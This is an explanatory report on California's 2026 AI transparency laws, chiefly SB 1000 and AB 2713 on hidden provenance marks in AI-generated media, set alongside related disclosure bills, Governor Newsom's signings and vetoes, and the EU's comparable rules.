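# California's 2026 AI transparency laws: the disclosure duties and Governor Newsom's decisions

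## What California already required before the 2026 bills

California's 2026 AI transparency laws require AI developers, online platforms, businesses and employers to disclose when and how they use AI. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the main ones. Two of them, Senate Bill (SB) 1000 and Assembly Bill (AB) 2713, change the state's rules for marking AI-generated images, video and audio. He signed both on September 30, 2026, his last day to act. Most of the AI bills he vetoed dealt with other issues. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, reported that he vetoed two union-backed bills meant to protect health care workers.

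SB 1000 and AB 2713 amend an existing law, the AI Transparency Act, and are hard to understand without its terminology and earlier text.

### Marks in a picture

When an image generator produces a photorealistic image of a flooded street in Sacramento, the file contains the pixels that make up the picture and some text that a viewer does not normally see, such as the name of the program, the date and the dimensions. This text is metadata, which California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024) defines broadly as "structural or descriptive information about data."

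A watermark, in the technical sense, is a pattern in the picture's pixels. The generator changes many pixel values by amounts too small to see, and matching software can detect the pattern. A screenshot is a new file, so it usually loses the original's metadata, but it copies the picture and may keep the watermark. People also use "watermark" for a visible logo across a picture. The Act, as it stood in August 2026, does not define the word.

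The image company uses a digital signature to vouch for a record of how the file was made. It writes the record ("our system made this picture at 3:14 p.m."), then uses a secret key to compute a code from it. Anyone can check the code with a second key that the company publishes, and the check fails if somebody has edited the record. A valid signature shows who attested to the record, but not whether the record is true.

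The Act sorts disclosures by whether a person can notice them. A caption reading "AI-generated" in the corner of the flood picture is a manifest disclosure. A latent disclosure is "present but not manifest." It can be a metadata entry, an invisible watermark or both, and software can read it.

Provenance data is the wider term for information about where a file came from and how it has changed. State Senator Josh Becker, a co-author of the Act, compared it to a "nutrition list" at a news conference, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content*. Some of this information could expose the person who made the picture, so the Act distinguishes personal data from system provenance data, which nobody can reasonably tie to a particular user. The name and version of the image generator are system provenance data. The user's account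 name is personal, and the free checking tool that the Act requires may not reveal it.

### The AI Transparency Act on August 2, 2026

Newsom signed the original bill, SB 942, in September 2024, and the National Law Review attributes it to concern about deceptive deepfakes, meaning realistic AI-made fakes of people or events. Legislative staff listed the harms as nonconsensual sexual deepfakes, scams and targeted political disinformation in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026).

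SB 942 applied to "covered providers", meaning anyone who produced a generative AI system that was publicly accessible in California and had more than 1 million monthly visitors or users. The text did not require those users to be Californians. The duties applied to images, video and audio but not to text, so a chatbot's written answer needed no mark. The Act also exempted products that offer only video games, television, films or interactive experiences that users did not generate.

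Its central duty was the latent disclosure, a mark that the developer had to put in each file. The mark had to include the company's name, the name and version of the AI system, the time and date, and a unique identifier, or link to a permanent web page with the same information. It also had to follow widely accepted industry standards and be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove." The law qualified both the content and durability requirements by technical feasibility, which gave developers room to argue over how much it demanded.

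The drafting was also inconsistent. The compulsory hidden mark applied to content that a system "created," while the optional visible label applied to content it "created or altered." If an AI system added floodwater to a real photograph of a dry street, then on a literal reading the developer had to offer a visible label for the result but did not have to include a hidden mark. Yet the passage on hidden marks also refers to the system that "created or altered the content."

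The 2024 law required developers to offer users a visible label that was clear, conspicuous and hard to remove, but users could decline it. Someone who wants to pass off a fake flood as news will decline it, so the law depended on the hidden mark, and on people checking for it, to counter deliberate deception.

For that purpose each covered provider had to run a free public tool, which SB 942 called an AI detection tool and SB 1000 has since renamed a disclosure verification tool. A person could upload a file or paste a link, and other software could query the tool automatically. The tool had to report whether the provider's own system had made or altered the content, along with any system provenance data it found. Covering only the provider's own system is a serious limit. If one company's tool finds nothing in the flood picture, it may still have come from another company's generator, and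 the person checking has to try the next tool.

Under SB 942, a developer that licensed its system to another business also had to require by contract that the licensee keep the system able to add the hidden mark. If the developer learned that the licensee had disabled this ability, it had 96 hours to revoke the license.

Violations cost $5,000 each, and every day of noncompliance counted as a separate violation, so a developer out of compliance for all of September 2026 would have owed at least $150,000. Only the attorney general, a city attorney or a county counsel could sue. The Act gave private citizens no right to sue, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

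### What AB 853 added in 2025

SB 942 set January 1, 2026, as the start date for these duties, but AB 853, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, moved it to August 2, 2026. According to an Assembly analysis from the California Legislature (2025), the delay was meant to align the Act with the European Union's AI Act. In Senator Josh Becker's press release *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the academics who led work on Europe's marking rules credited the California law with an "instrumental role" in shaping them. The release's title puts the start date a day too early.

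The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) also extended the Act beyond developers to large online platforms, starting January 1, 2027, because a hidden mark does the public little good if a social network deletes it on upload or never shows it to anyone. These platforms are social media, file-sharing services, stand-alone search engines and mass messaging services (those that let a user send content to more than 100 people at once) that had more than 2 million unique monthly users in the preceding 12 months.

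AB 853 required such a platform to look for provenance data in a widely adopted standard format and tell users whether any was available, which AI system or device had made or substantially altered the content, and whether there were digital signatures. The platform had to let users inspect the system provenance data and, to the extent technically feasible, could not knowingly remove it. The bill did not require a platform to judge whether an unmarked picture was AI-made. AB 2713 revised these duties before they applied.

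From the same date, AB 853 bars websites that host downloadable AI models from knowingly offering a system that does not add the disclosures the Act requires. These sites distribute a model's source code or its weights, the numbers it learns in training that determine how it behaves. The duty closes a gap, because anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own computer and so avoid any disclosures added on the developer's servers.

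The hosting rule is the loosest part of the bill. The word "knowingly" means that a site has no express duty to test the models it offers. It is also unclear how the rule applied to models from small developers, because the ban covers any system that does not place the Act's disclosures, but in 2025 only developers with more than 1 million monthly users had to place them. SB 1000 has since removed that threshold. The penalties are also weaker for hosting sites. They are liable for $5,000 per violation like anyone else, but the clause that makes each day a new violation lists only covered providers, large online platforms and makers of capture devices. A site that offered a forbidden model for a year could argue that it had committed one violation.

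Capture devices are cameras, phones with cameras or microphones, and voice recorders. For devices first produced for sale in California on or after January 1, 2028, the manufacturer must offer a latent disclosure that contains the manufacturer's name, the device's name and version, and the time and date. The device must add this disclosure by default, but the law also calls it an option for the user, which suggests that owners can turn it off. Manufacturers must comply only as far as is technically feasible and consistent with widely adopted standards.

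In an analysis of AB 2713 for the California Legislature, committee staff summed up the combined scheme as AI developers marking their content as "fake" and device makers marking theirs as "real." The word "real" slightly overstates what a camera's mark shows. The mark is evidence that a device recorded something at a certain time, and a phone recording the fake flood from a screen would add the same mark.

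### Other disclosure laws already in force

Three other laws required disclosures about AI systems themselves. According to the law firm Pillsbury, SB 53 has required large developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, to publish safety frameworks, report their assessments of catastrophic risk and give whistleblowers an anonymous channel since January 1, 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. SB 243, which Newsom signed on the same day as AB 853, covers companion chatbots, which maintain human-like social relationships with users. Axios' *California's next AI chatbots fight* (2025) explained that operators must disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human, and that minors also get regular reminders.

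### How a California bill becomes law

California's Legislature works in two-year sessions. Its *2026 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2026) set August 31 as the last day for either house to pass bills, with narrow exceptions, and September 30 as the governor's deadline to act on bills that reached him at the end of the session. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reported that legislators passed dozens of AI and privacy bills on August 31 alone.

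The governor can sign a bill, veto it or do nothing. Under the state constitution (Justia, *California Constitution*), a vetoed bill returns to the house where it began, and a two-thirds vote of the members of each house can override the veto. A bill that he neither signs nor returns by September 30 becomes law, whereas a president can sometimes block a federal bill by leaving it unsigned, which is called a pocket veto. The 2025–26 session closed on November 30, so reviving a vetoed bill now requires introducing a new one in the session that convenes on December 7, 2026.

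Once a bill becomes law, the Secretary of State gives it a chapter number in that year's statutes, and lawyers then call it chaptered. If two bills from the same year amend the same section, the one with the higher chapter number prevails, according to the California Office of Legislative Counsel's *Glossary*, unless the drafters wrote them to fit together. Bill records at CalMatters (2026), a nonprofit newsroom, list SB 1000 as Chapter 861 and AB 2713 as Chapter 856, so SB 1000 would ordinarily prevail if the two conflicted over the same section.

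Public.Law's *Government Code section 9600* gives the usual rule that a statute takes effect on the first January 1 after a 90-day period from its enactment. Ninety days from September 30, the final day for signing, is December 29, so ordinary bills signed that day still take effect on January 1, 2027. Lawmakers can also set a later date for particular duties to begin, which is why SB 942 took effect in January 2025 but imposed no duties until August 2026.

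An urgency statute takes effect as soon as it becomes law. It needs a two-thirds vote in each house, while most bills need a simple majority, according to the California Department of General Services' *Bills (AB/SB)* (1998). SB 1000 is an urgency statute and took effect on September 30, 59 days after the developer duties it rewrites began to apply.

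## Which bills reached the governor, and which he signed or vetoed

At least seven bills with an AI disclosure duty, including SB 1000, reached Newsom in 2026, and he signed all seven. The table also includes five related bills: one on AI-written public comments and four on health care, two of which he vetoed. Most of the dates and chapter numbers come from CalMatters' bill records, and those for SB 1159 come from GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026).

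| Bill (author) | Who must disclose what, and to whom | Outcome in 2026 | Starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1000 (Becker) | AI developers must put a hidden mark in images, video and audio, for anyone who checks the file | Law, September 30, Chapter 861 | September 30, 2026 |
| AB 2713 (Wicks) | Large online platforms must show users the provenance data in content | Law, September 30, Chapter 856 | January 1, 2027 |
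| SB 1050 | Advertisers must tell the audience about a prominent synthetic performer | Law, September 16, Chapter 246 | January 1, 2027* |
| AB 1609 (Zbur) | Businesses with revenue above $500 million must tell customers that a chatbot is not human, if they could be misled | Law, September 28, Chapter 733 | January 1, 2027* |
| SB 1119 (Padilla and others) | Companion chatbot operators must document risks to children, submit to outside audits and give the attorney general the audit report on request | Law, September 10, Chapter 190 | July 1, 2027 |
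| SB 947 (McNerney) | Employers must tell employees if they relied mainly on an automated decision system to discipline or fire them | Law, September 30, Chapter 859 | July 1, 2027 |
| SB 951 (Reyes) | Employers must state in layoff notices to workers and officials which job functions AI will automate | Law, September 30, Chapter 860 | January 1, 2027* |
| SB 1159 (Cabaldon) | Related bill: an AI system is not a "person" under open-government laws | Law, September 30, Chapter 863 | January 1, 2027* |
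| AB 1979 (Bonta) | Related bill: health facilities must let licensed professionals use their own judgment | Law, September 30, Chapter 854 | January 1, 2027* |
| SB 503 (Weber Pierson) | Related bill: developers must take reasonable steps to reduce bias in clinical decision tools | Law, September 30, Chapter 857 | January 1, 2027* |
| AB 2575 | Related bill: employers could not have retaliated against patient-care workers for using their own judgment | Veto, September 30 | None |
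| SB 903 | Related bill: employers could not have replaced mental health workers with AI | Veto, September 30 | None |

An asterisk marks the default start date, which a bill's text can postpone for particular duties.

As of early December 2026, SB 1000 is the only one of the seven disclosure laws in effect. Four more take effect in January, and employers and companion chatbot operators must comply from July 2027, after Newsom leaves office.

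### Why counts of "AI bills" differ

Sources disagree on the session's total because "AI bill" has no fixed meaning. The unions listed nine bills that they saw as protecting workers. Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026), a lawyers' summary updated on October 14, covers 13 bills, of which Newsom signed 12. Seven are privacy bills, and some have little to do with AI. AB 883, for example, makes data brokers check for deletion requests every 30 days instead of every 45. The summary leaves out AB 2713 and SB 951, two of the seven disclosure laws.

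A CalMatters story, republished by the local news site Lost Coast Outpost as *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), grouped the bills differently. It counted among Newsom's measures on AI "and related systems" more than a dozen bills to protect children from technology, several on data centers and two on monitoring AI models. The children's bills and the nine union bills together come to more than 20. Adding the data center bills, the two monitoring bills, SB 1000 and AB 2713 brings the total to nearly 30. Privacy bills, which WilmerHale included in its count of "dozens", raise it further.

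The governor's office also used a loose definition. Its September 30 announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), included a law on companies that make synthetic genes. None of these totals is a count of disclosure laws.

### The order in which Newsom acted

Newsom did not act on the bills in the order they reached him. SB 1159 passed the Assembly 74–0 and the Senate 37–0 and reached him on August 28, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026), but he waited until the last day to act on it. The companion chatbot bill, SB 1119, cleared the Legislature on August 31, and he signed it ten days later.

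Newsom first signed two bills on oversight of AI systems, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9. They create a state-recognized framework for auditing AI, which includes independent verification organizations that assess AI systems. WilmerHale called California the third state with such a law, after Connecticut and Virginia, and advised organizations that rely on AI to expect outside assessments to matter more for compliance. Unlike a label, an audit opens the company's system to a specialist, and the public may learn only the specialist's conclusion, or nothing.

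Newsom signed three child-safety bills on September 10. AB 1709 bars addictive features, such as autoplay, for users under 16. AB 2246 replaces the Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, an earlier California law on children's data and online services. According to Technology Law, the new version drops the requirement that businesses assess risks to children's data, a requirement that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, had deemed unconstitutional. SB 1119, however, requires a different risk assessment. According to CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026), operators must perform and document a "comprehensive risk assessment" before they release a new or substantially changed companion chatbot. The law also requires audit reports, but these stay confidential when the attorney general obtains them, so parents will not be able to get them from that office.

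Newsom approved two more disclosure bills before the deadline. The bill on AI-generated performers in advertisements became law on September 16 as Chapter 246, according to CalMatters' *SB 1050* (2026). The bill on customer service chatbots became law on September 28 as Chapter 733, according to CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026). CalMatters' *What bills did Gavin Newsom sign into law* (2026) put the number of bills he signed that year in the hundreds.

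Newsom signed the other disclosure bills on September 30. His office's announcement was mostly about work and health care, and included one line each on SB 1000 and AB 2713 under the heading "Know what's real. Know what's AI."

The governor's description of AB 2713 as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark" is misleading. According to the CalMatters record of the final text, the ban on removing provenance data applies only to large online platforms, so someone who deliberately removes the watermark from a fake before uploading it does not break this rule.

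The governor's office described SB 1000 more vaguely, as updating the AI Transparency Act for "evolving technology" and ensuring that Californians can identify AI-generated material. That description overstates the bill's effect, since the Act's marking duties do not cover text. The office also linked to signing messages, in which a governor explains a decision, for AB 1331 and AB 1883. Both bills concern workplace surveillance, not disclosure to the public.

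SB 1159 also does less than the governor's office suggested when it said the bill makes clear that comments at local government meetings "must come from real people, not AI bots." According to GovBuddy, the bill excludes AI systems from the meaning of "person" in laws on public records and open meetings. But a resident who reads out a comment written by a chatbot is still a person, and the exclusion alone does not require her to say that a chatbot wrote it. Legislators knew that people used AI this way. Staff noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) that generative AI had made it easier to take part in government by helping people draft comments.

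The same day, Newsom signed an executive order to call artificial intelligence "Artificial Intelligence" in California, partly as a joke at the White House's expense. In the announcement, he said, "Super intelligence is clearly not coming from the White House."

### Pressure from unions and business

The unions had been pressing Newsom since February. Bloomberg Government's *Unions From Early Primary States Heap Pressure on Newsom Over AI* (2026) reported that labor leaders from Nevada and other states with early Democratic primaries said he could not count on their support if he ran for president in 2028 unless he was tougher on the technology industry. They objected to his October 2025 veto of SB 7, an earlier attempt to stop employers from leaving discipline and dismissals to software.

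By September, nine union-backed bills had reached Governor Newsom. Liz Shuler, president of the national union federation AFL-CIO, wrote to him that they were "a floor to protect workers from the worst abuse of AI in the workplace."

Newsom signed seven of the unions' nine bills and vetoed SB 903 and AB 2575. An early version of the CalMatters story on September 30, which Lost Coast Outpost republished, reported that he had passed over several of the bills, including those two, and that their outcome was unknown. Johnson had updated the story by the next day, and the headline now said labor got "most" of what it had demanded instead of "only some."

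The unions were mostly pleased. The president of the California Nurses Association called it "a historic day," even though the vetoed bills concerned health care. Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser Permanente, told Johnson that software meant to score her empathy had trouble with her hoarse voice. She was unhappy about the vetoes but called the signings "a big win for us." The AFL-CIO's spokesperson said it was too soon to discuss an endorsement.

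The count of seven out of nine doesn't show that some bills had lost important provisions along the way. SB 947, the successor to SB 7, is the clearest example. By the time it passed, it no longer gave workers an appeals process or the right to sue, and no longer covered contractors. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, which co-sponsored it, said it "should be a stronger bill."

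Employers had fought even this version. WilmerHale reported that CalChamber, the state chamber of commerce, led the opposition and argued that SB 947's "overly broad definitions or undefined standards" would make compliance difficult. In a press release from the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Shuler described a huge corporate lobbying campaign that cost "millions of dollars", but gave no breakdown.

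The threat over 2028 may have changed Newsom's mind, but the bill had also changed. Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025) reports that when he vetoed SB 7, he said he shared its author's concerns but found the rules overly broad. He could therefore have signed a narrower bill a year later without any pressure from unions. His vetoes of SB 903 and AB 2575 also suggest that the unions' influence had limits.

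National politics gave Newsom another reason to sign. At the end of September, the heads of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed self-regulation over government oversight. Shuler contrasted that meeting with the California signings, and Newsom also contrasted the state with the White House in his announcement.

The union campaign explains only part of the disclosure package. Three of the seven disclosure laws, SB 947, SB 951 and AB 1609, are on the Federation's list of signed bills that unions sponsored or supported. SB 1000 was instead a response to concerns about deepfakes and scams, and it had passed the Senate 33–1 before the summer, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026).

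### The veto of AB 1542

Newsom's veto of AB 1542, a privacy bill, also matters to disclosure. The bill would have amended the California Consumer Privacy Act, the state's main privacy law, to stop businesses and their contractors from selling consumers' sensitive personal information to third parties or sharing it with them. Under a narrow exception, commercial credit reporting agencies could still have sold a Social Security number to verify a consumer's connection to a business the consumer owned.

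Newsom vetoed AB 1542, which would have banned the sale of consumers' sensitive information. Existing law requires businesses to notify consumers when they collect this information. The bill would have removed that requirement, on the theory that consumers needed no warning about sales that were no longer legal. The veto kept the notice requirement and left the sales legal. It was the only veto among the 13 bills that Technology Law followed, and the summary gives no reason for it.

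### Disclosure proposals that never reached him

Two closely watched bills did not reach Newsom and expired when the legislative session ended. AB 412 dealt with copyrighted material that developers use to train AI, and AB 1018 dealt with automated decisions about people.

Legislators removed other proposals from bills that did reach him. Earlier drafts of SB 951 would have required employers to notify the state when they stopped hiring because of AI, with fines of up to $500 a day for failing to do so. According to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), the final law instead requires the state's Employment Development Department to report to the Legislature by January 1, 2028, on how AI affects hiring. The department will have to do this without the notices, which would have given it direct evidence. Layoff notices will not provide that evidence, because a company can leave vacancies unfilled without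 laying anyone off.

Legislators also reduced the information workers can get under SB 947. An earlier draft entitled workers to a copy of the past 12 months of data the system had mainly relied on, while the version in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) entitles them to a description of that data. Employers can prepare a description more easily, but workers will find it harder to check for mistakes.

Newsom vetoed AB 2575 after the Legislature had removed its disclosure duties. Earlier drafts would have let health care staff ask for an inventory of the clinical decision tools in use at their workplace, but the bill he vetoed no longer contained this right, according to CalMatters (2026).

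## The hidden mark that AI image, video and audio makers must add

Anyone who makes a generative AI system that the public can use in California must now put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio it produces. The AI Transparency Act first applied this duty only to the largest developers, starting August 2, 2026. SB 1000 extended it to smaller developers on September 30 and changed what the mark must contain. SB 1000 also ended developers' duty to offer users a visible label, a change that one of the bill's supporters objected to.

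### Who has to add it

The Act applies to "covered providers," which the final text, reproduced in CalMatters (2026), defines as a person that "creates, codes, or otherwise produces" a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. SB 1000 deleted SB 942's threshold of 1 million monthly users without replacing it, so a two-person startup has the same marking duty as the largest AI company.

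The Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) explains that the deletion was meant to extend the marking duty to people who download and modify open-source systems. Under the 2024 law, someone could have downloaded a free image generator, removed the code that added the marks and offered the result on a website with 5,000 monthly visitors without being subject to the duty.

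Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 1000, gave another reason in the same analysis: existing marking standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model. That argument is good for a company that trained its own model, but weaker for the people staff had in mind, who modify free models and have spent almost nothing on development. The definition also leaves some doubt about whether it covers them, because it mentions producing a system but not modifying one. A court would probably accept that a person who alters a generator and publishes the new version has produced a system.

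Now that the threshold is gone, the words "publicly accessible" are the main limit on which systems the law covers. They seem to exclude a tool that a hospital builds for its own staff, but it is less clear whether they exclude a generator that a company sells only to other businesses. TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked for a clear exemption for business uses, arguing that a developer cannot know or control what its customers make. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) quotes the request. The final text contains no such exemption, so a developer that sells only to businesses will have to argue that its system is not publicly accessible.

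Nobody knows how many more developers the change covers, and the Legislature gave the state no extra money to find them. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the state Department of Justice did not expect a significant effect on its budget. That forecast makes sense only if the department expects to pursue few of the small developers.

### What the mark must contain

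Levee Labs, a fictional company, has an image generator with 40,000 monthly users. On September 29, 2026, it was not a covered provider because SB 942 required 1 million. Its generator could produce a photorealistic picture of a flooded Sacramento street with no mark. SB 1000 took effect the next day and gave newly covered developers no grace period. If a user made the same picture on October 1, the file needed a mark with the following information.

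| What the mark must convey | Example for the flood picture |
|---|---|
| Name of the covered provider | Levee Labs |
| Name and version of the AI system | Levee Image 2.1 |
| Time and date of creation or alteration | October 1, 2026, 3:14 p.m. |
| Unique identifier | LL-7F3A-90C2 |
| Whether the system created or altered the content | Created |
| Whether the system is designed mainly as assistive technology | Not required until January 1, 2029 |

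Levee Labs can put this information in the file or link to a permanent web page that contains it. The link is useful for invisible watermarks, which hold very little data. None of the required items identifies the user or includes their prompt.

On September 29, a developer with 2 million users already had to add a hidden mark and offer its users a visible label. On October 1, it still had to add the mark, now with the new item on creation or alteration, but it could withdraw the label.

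The new item, "whether the GenAI system created or altered the content," is ambiguous. It could call for a simple yes, or it could require the developer to specify which of the two happened. The second reading makes more sense, because a mark that names the system already shows that the system was involved. It is also more useful, because readers would want to know whether a generator invented a flood or only retouched the sky above a real one.

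SB 1000 also fixed the 2024 law's inconsistency about altered content. The duty now expressly covers content that a system "created or altered," so if Levee Image adds floodwater to a picture of a dry street, the edited picture needs a mark.

If another company's generator made the street and Levee Image added the water, the picture may already contain that company's mark. Levee Labs must add its own mark, but the marking section does not require it to preserve the first one. The first mark should be more likely to survive if its developer met the duty to make marks hard to remove.

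The Act does not require a mark on text, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that produce text. The developer of a text-only chatbot is therefore technically a covered provider but has no output that it must mark.

The Act still calls the mark a "latent disclosure," although SB 1000 deleted the definitions of "latent" and "manifest." The deletion gives developers only a weak argument that a small caption in the corner of the picture is enough. "Latent" ordinarily means hidden, and the bill's findings distinguish latent from manifest information. A caption would also have to meet the rules on durability and technical standards, which is hard if a user can crop it off.

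### Durability, standards and technical limits

The mark must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove or tamper with." SB 1000 added the words about tampering, which cover a person who changes the mark without removing it, for example to make the flood picture seem to come from another company's generator.

This is a high standard for a technology that Becker himself described as immature. In his statement to the committees, he wrote that some marking methods could not yet withstand file compression, added noise or a change of file type. Assembly staff called watermarking a technology "in its infancy."

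The Act requires the mark only "to the extent it is technically feasible." SB 942, the 2024 law, required the listed information only as far as was "technically feasible and reasonable." SB 1000 moved the limit to the start of the marking rule, so it now applies to every requirement for the mark, and developers can now argue that complying with industry standards is not feasible. But SB 1000 also deleted "and reasonable," so a developer can no longer argue that a feasible mark would be unreasonable because, for example, it costs too much.

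The Act does not define technical feasibility or assign an agency to decide what is feasible. It also doesn't say whether the test is what the best engineers can do or what Levee Labs can do. A judge will have to settle both questions if the attorney general or a local government lawyer sues. The word "technically" suggests that a small budget will be a poor excuse, especially where free marking software exists.

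The mark must also be "compliant or interoperable with widely recognized industry standards," but the Act does not name any. An obvious candidate is the specification from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It defines a format for signed records of where a file came from.

Becker was concerned that large online platforms would never read nonstandard marks. AB 853 required platforms to look for data only in a widely adopted format, so a developer could have complied with its own duty by using a mark that no platform recognized. As Becker introduced it in February, SB 1000 would also have let a developer use a nonstandard mark as long as the developer's own checking tool could read it, but he reversed that in March.

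SB 942 required developers' marks to be "consistent with widely accepted industry standards," so Becker overstated the problem when he told the committees that the law did not require consistency with widely adopted standards. The problem was that SB 942 and AB 853 described the standards differently.

SB 1000 reduces this mismatch but does not eliminate it. The hidden mark must follow "widely recognized" industry standards, while the Act's definition of provenance data refers to specifications adopted by "an established standards-setting body". Several large companies could agree on an invisible watermark without taking it to such a body. The watermark might then satisfy the developers' duty without counting as provenance data, and platforms might have no duty to show it.

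### Edits that need no mark

Developers do not have to mark content that their systems changed only by "minor modification." The Act lists these changes:

- changes to brightness, contrast or color
- sharpening
- saturating
- file resizing
- scaling
- cropping
- file format conversions
- denoising and removal of background noise in audio

Many phones and editing programs use AI for this kind of work. If every brightened holiday photo had an AI mark, people could learn very little from the mark about whether a picture was genuine.

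The list is weak because it depends on the editing technique and ignores the effect. If a photograph shows one flooded driveway on an otherwise dry street, an AI editor could crop out everything but the driveway, and the picture would seem to show a serious flood. That crop needs no mark, although replacing a gray cloud with a white one might. The exception for color has no limit either, so an editor could turn a clear river brown to make it look polluted.

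Some of the terms are also vague. AI "upscaling" programs enlarge a blurry face by adding detail the camera never recorded, and a developer could call that scaling. "Denoising" might include removing grain from photographs, or the words "in audio" might limit it to sound. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, asked in the spring for more specific descriptions. In June, Becker removed "resampling" from the list and changed "resizing" to "file resizing," but left most of the terms unchanged.

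The exception may help prevent one kind of fraud. Assembly staff described how someone could use an AI system "like a copy machine" by uploading an authentic picture, getting it back unchanged except for an AI watermark, and then presenting the real picture as a fake. SB 1000 does not require a developer to mark a picture that its system returned unchanged or only cropped. But the Act does not forbid the mark, so a developer that marks every output because it is easier will still enable this fraud.

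### Exemptions for video games and assistive technology

SB 1000 narrows the 2024 law's exemption for entertainment and "interactive experiences" to cover only video games. An early draft would have exempted only games that could not produce highly realistic images. In June, after talks with the industry, Becker restored the 2024 exemption in full. He cut it back to video games on August 21, ten days before the session ended.

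Morrison Foerster's client alert *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the narrower exemption among the changes that could bring new businesses under the Act. Film studios are probably less affected than this suggests. A studio that uses somebody else's generator to make a scene does not become a covered provider, because it has not produced an AI system and offered it to the public. A streaming service that builds an image generator for its viewers would be covered. CITED welcomed the removal of "interactive experiences" from the exemption, because the Act had never defined the term and a chatbot company might have tried to use it to claim the exemption.

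The exemption for assistive technology took longer to settle. In February the bill exempted accessibility products designed to stop people from downloading or storing the output. Becker dropped this exemption in March.

Disability Rights California, an advocacy group, wrote to the Assembly committee on June 9 to object. People with conditions such as ALS or cerebral palsy may speak their own words through an AI voice, at work and in private. The group argued that marking this audio risked "mischaracterizing human-authored speech as synthetic content" and could reveal that the speaker had a disability. It suggested that the bill exempt assistive technologies that produce audio.

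Becker feared that bad actors would use an outright exemption to avoid the marks. His June draft instead required every mark to indicate whether the AI system was designed primarily as assistive technology. This partly answered the group's first complaint, because anyone who checked a recording would learn why the voice was synthetic. But it made the second problem worse, because a mark that once showed only that a voice was artificial would now suggest that the speaker was disabled.

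The August amendments gave the group more of what it wanted by exempting systems designed primarily as assistive technology from the Act until January 1, 2029, whether they produce audio, images or video. SB 1000 also bars developers from falsely claiming that a system qualifies for the exemption, with a penalty of $50,000 per violation.

In 2029 the exemption ends and the requirement from the June draft begins. A synthetic voice from an assistive device will then need a mark that identifies the device as assistive, and the flood picture's mark will have to indicate that Levee Image is not an assistive system. The Legislature has therefore postponed the requirement without resolving the privacy objection to it. Until then, the exemption leaves out some people who rely on synthetic voices, because it depends on what the developer designed the system to do. A woman with ALS who speaks through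 a general-purpose voice generator will have a mark in her recorded speech, even though she uses the generator as an assistive device.

### The dispute over visible labels

SB 1000 removes the duty to offer users a visible label but does not ban labels. Levee Labs may still offer one, and a user can still type "AI-generated" under a picture.

Becker argued that visible labels "create a binary signal." People who see labels on some pictures may assume that unlabeled ones are authentic and labeled ones are suspect, whether or not either is true. The problem is worse when labels are optional, because people who want to deceive will leave them off, and their pictures will look more authentic than honestly labeled ones.

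Supporters of the bill had other objections to labels. Senate staff reported concerns that people could easily fake labels. TechNet called the labeling requirements "unfeasible." The quoted part of its letter does not explain why, and adding a caption to a picture is far easier than hiding a durable mark in it.

ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports, which it did not identify, that people who trade images of child sexual abuse were labeling real images as AI-generated so that investigators would look elsewhere. Even if the reports are accurate, they are a better argument against trusting labels than against requiring developers to offer them, since an offender can type a false caption without a developer's help.

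CITED supported much of the bill but wanted to keep the visible label, which it called "the most accessible way" for consumers to quickly learn where content came from. People can read a label at once, while a hidden mark helps only if someone checks for it or a platform displays what it contains. CITED accepted that labels could mislead some people but thought their usefulness outweighed this risk "in the vast majority of use cases." It also pointed to Washington State, whose legislature had adopted a similar law, HB 1170, that included the visible label.

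The committee analyses cite no studies for either position. Becker's argument against optional labels is convincing, but it also applies to the hidden marks he preferred. Someone who checks the flood picture and finds no mark may conclude that it is real, even though it may have come from a developer that ignored the law. The problem will return in January 2027, when large online platforms must start showing users the provenance data in content, because users will see notices on some pictures and not on others.

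Those notices will have an advantage over the old labels because a platform can base them on a signed record it has checked, whereas anyone can add a caption or crop it off. CITED's objection is strongest where no platform checks the record, such as on a small website or in a private group chat, because people there may never learn that the hidden mark exists.

Despite CITED's objections, the final bill passed the Assembly 72–0 on August 25 and the Senate 40–0 two days later.

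### How the European Union's rules compare

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires both hidden marks and visible labels. These duties began on August 2, 2026, the same day as California's. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, systems already on the market by then had until December 2 to comply, a deadline that has just passed.

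Like California, the EU places the duty to add hidden marks on those who provide AI systems. They must mark output in a format that software can read, so that people can detect that it is artificial. The EU rule also covers text, though California's legislative staff wrote that it was "far less clear" how to watermark text than images or video. The EU addresses that difficulty with its own limit, requiring marks to be effective and robust only "as far as technically feasible." Its rule also takes the cost of marking into account, according to the European Commission, while California has deleted the word "reasonable." Unlike California's law, the Commission's summary of the EU duty does not list what each mark must contain.

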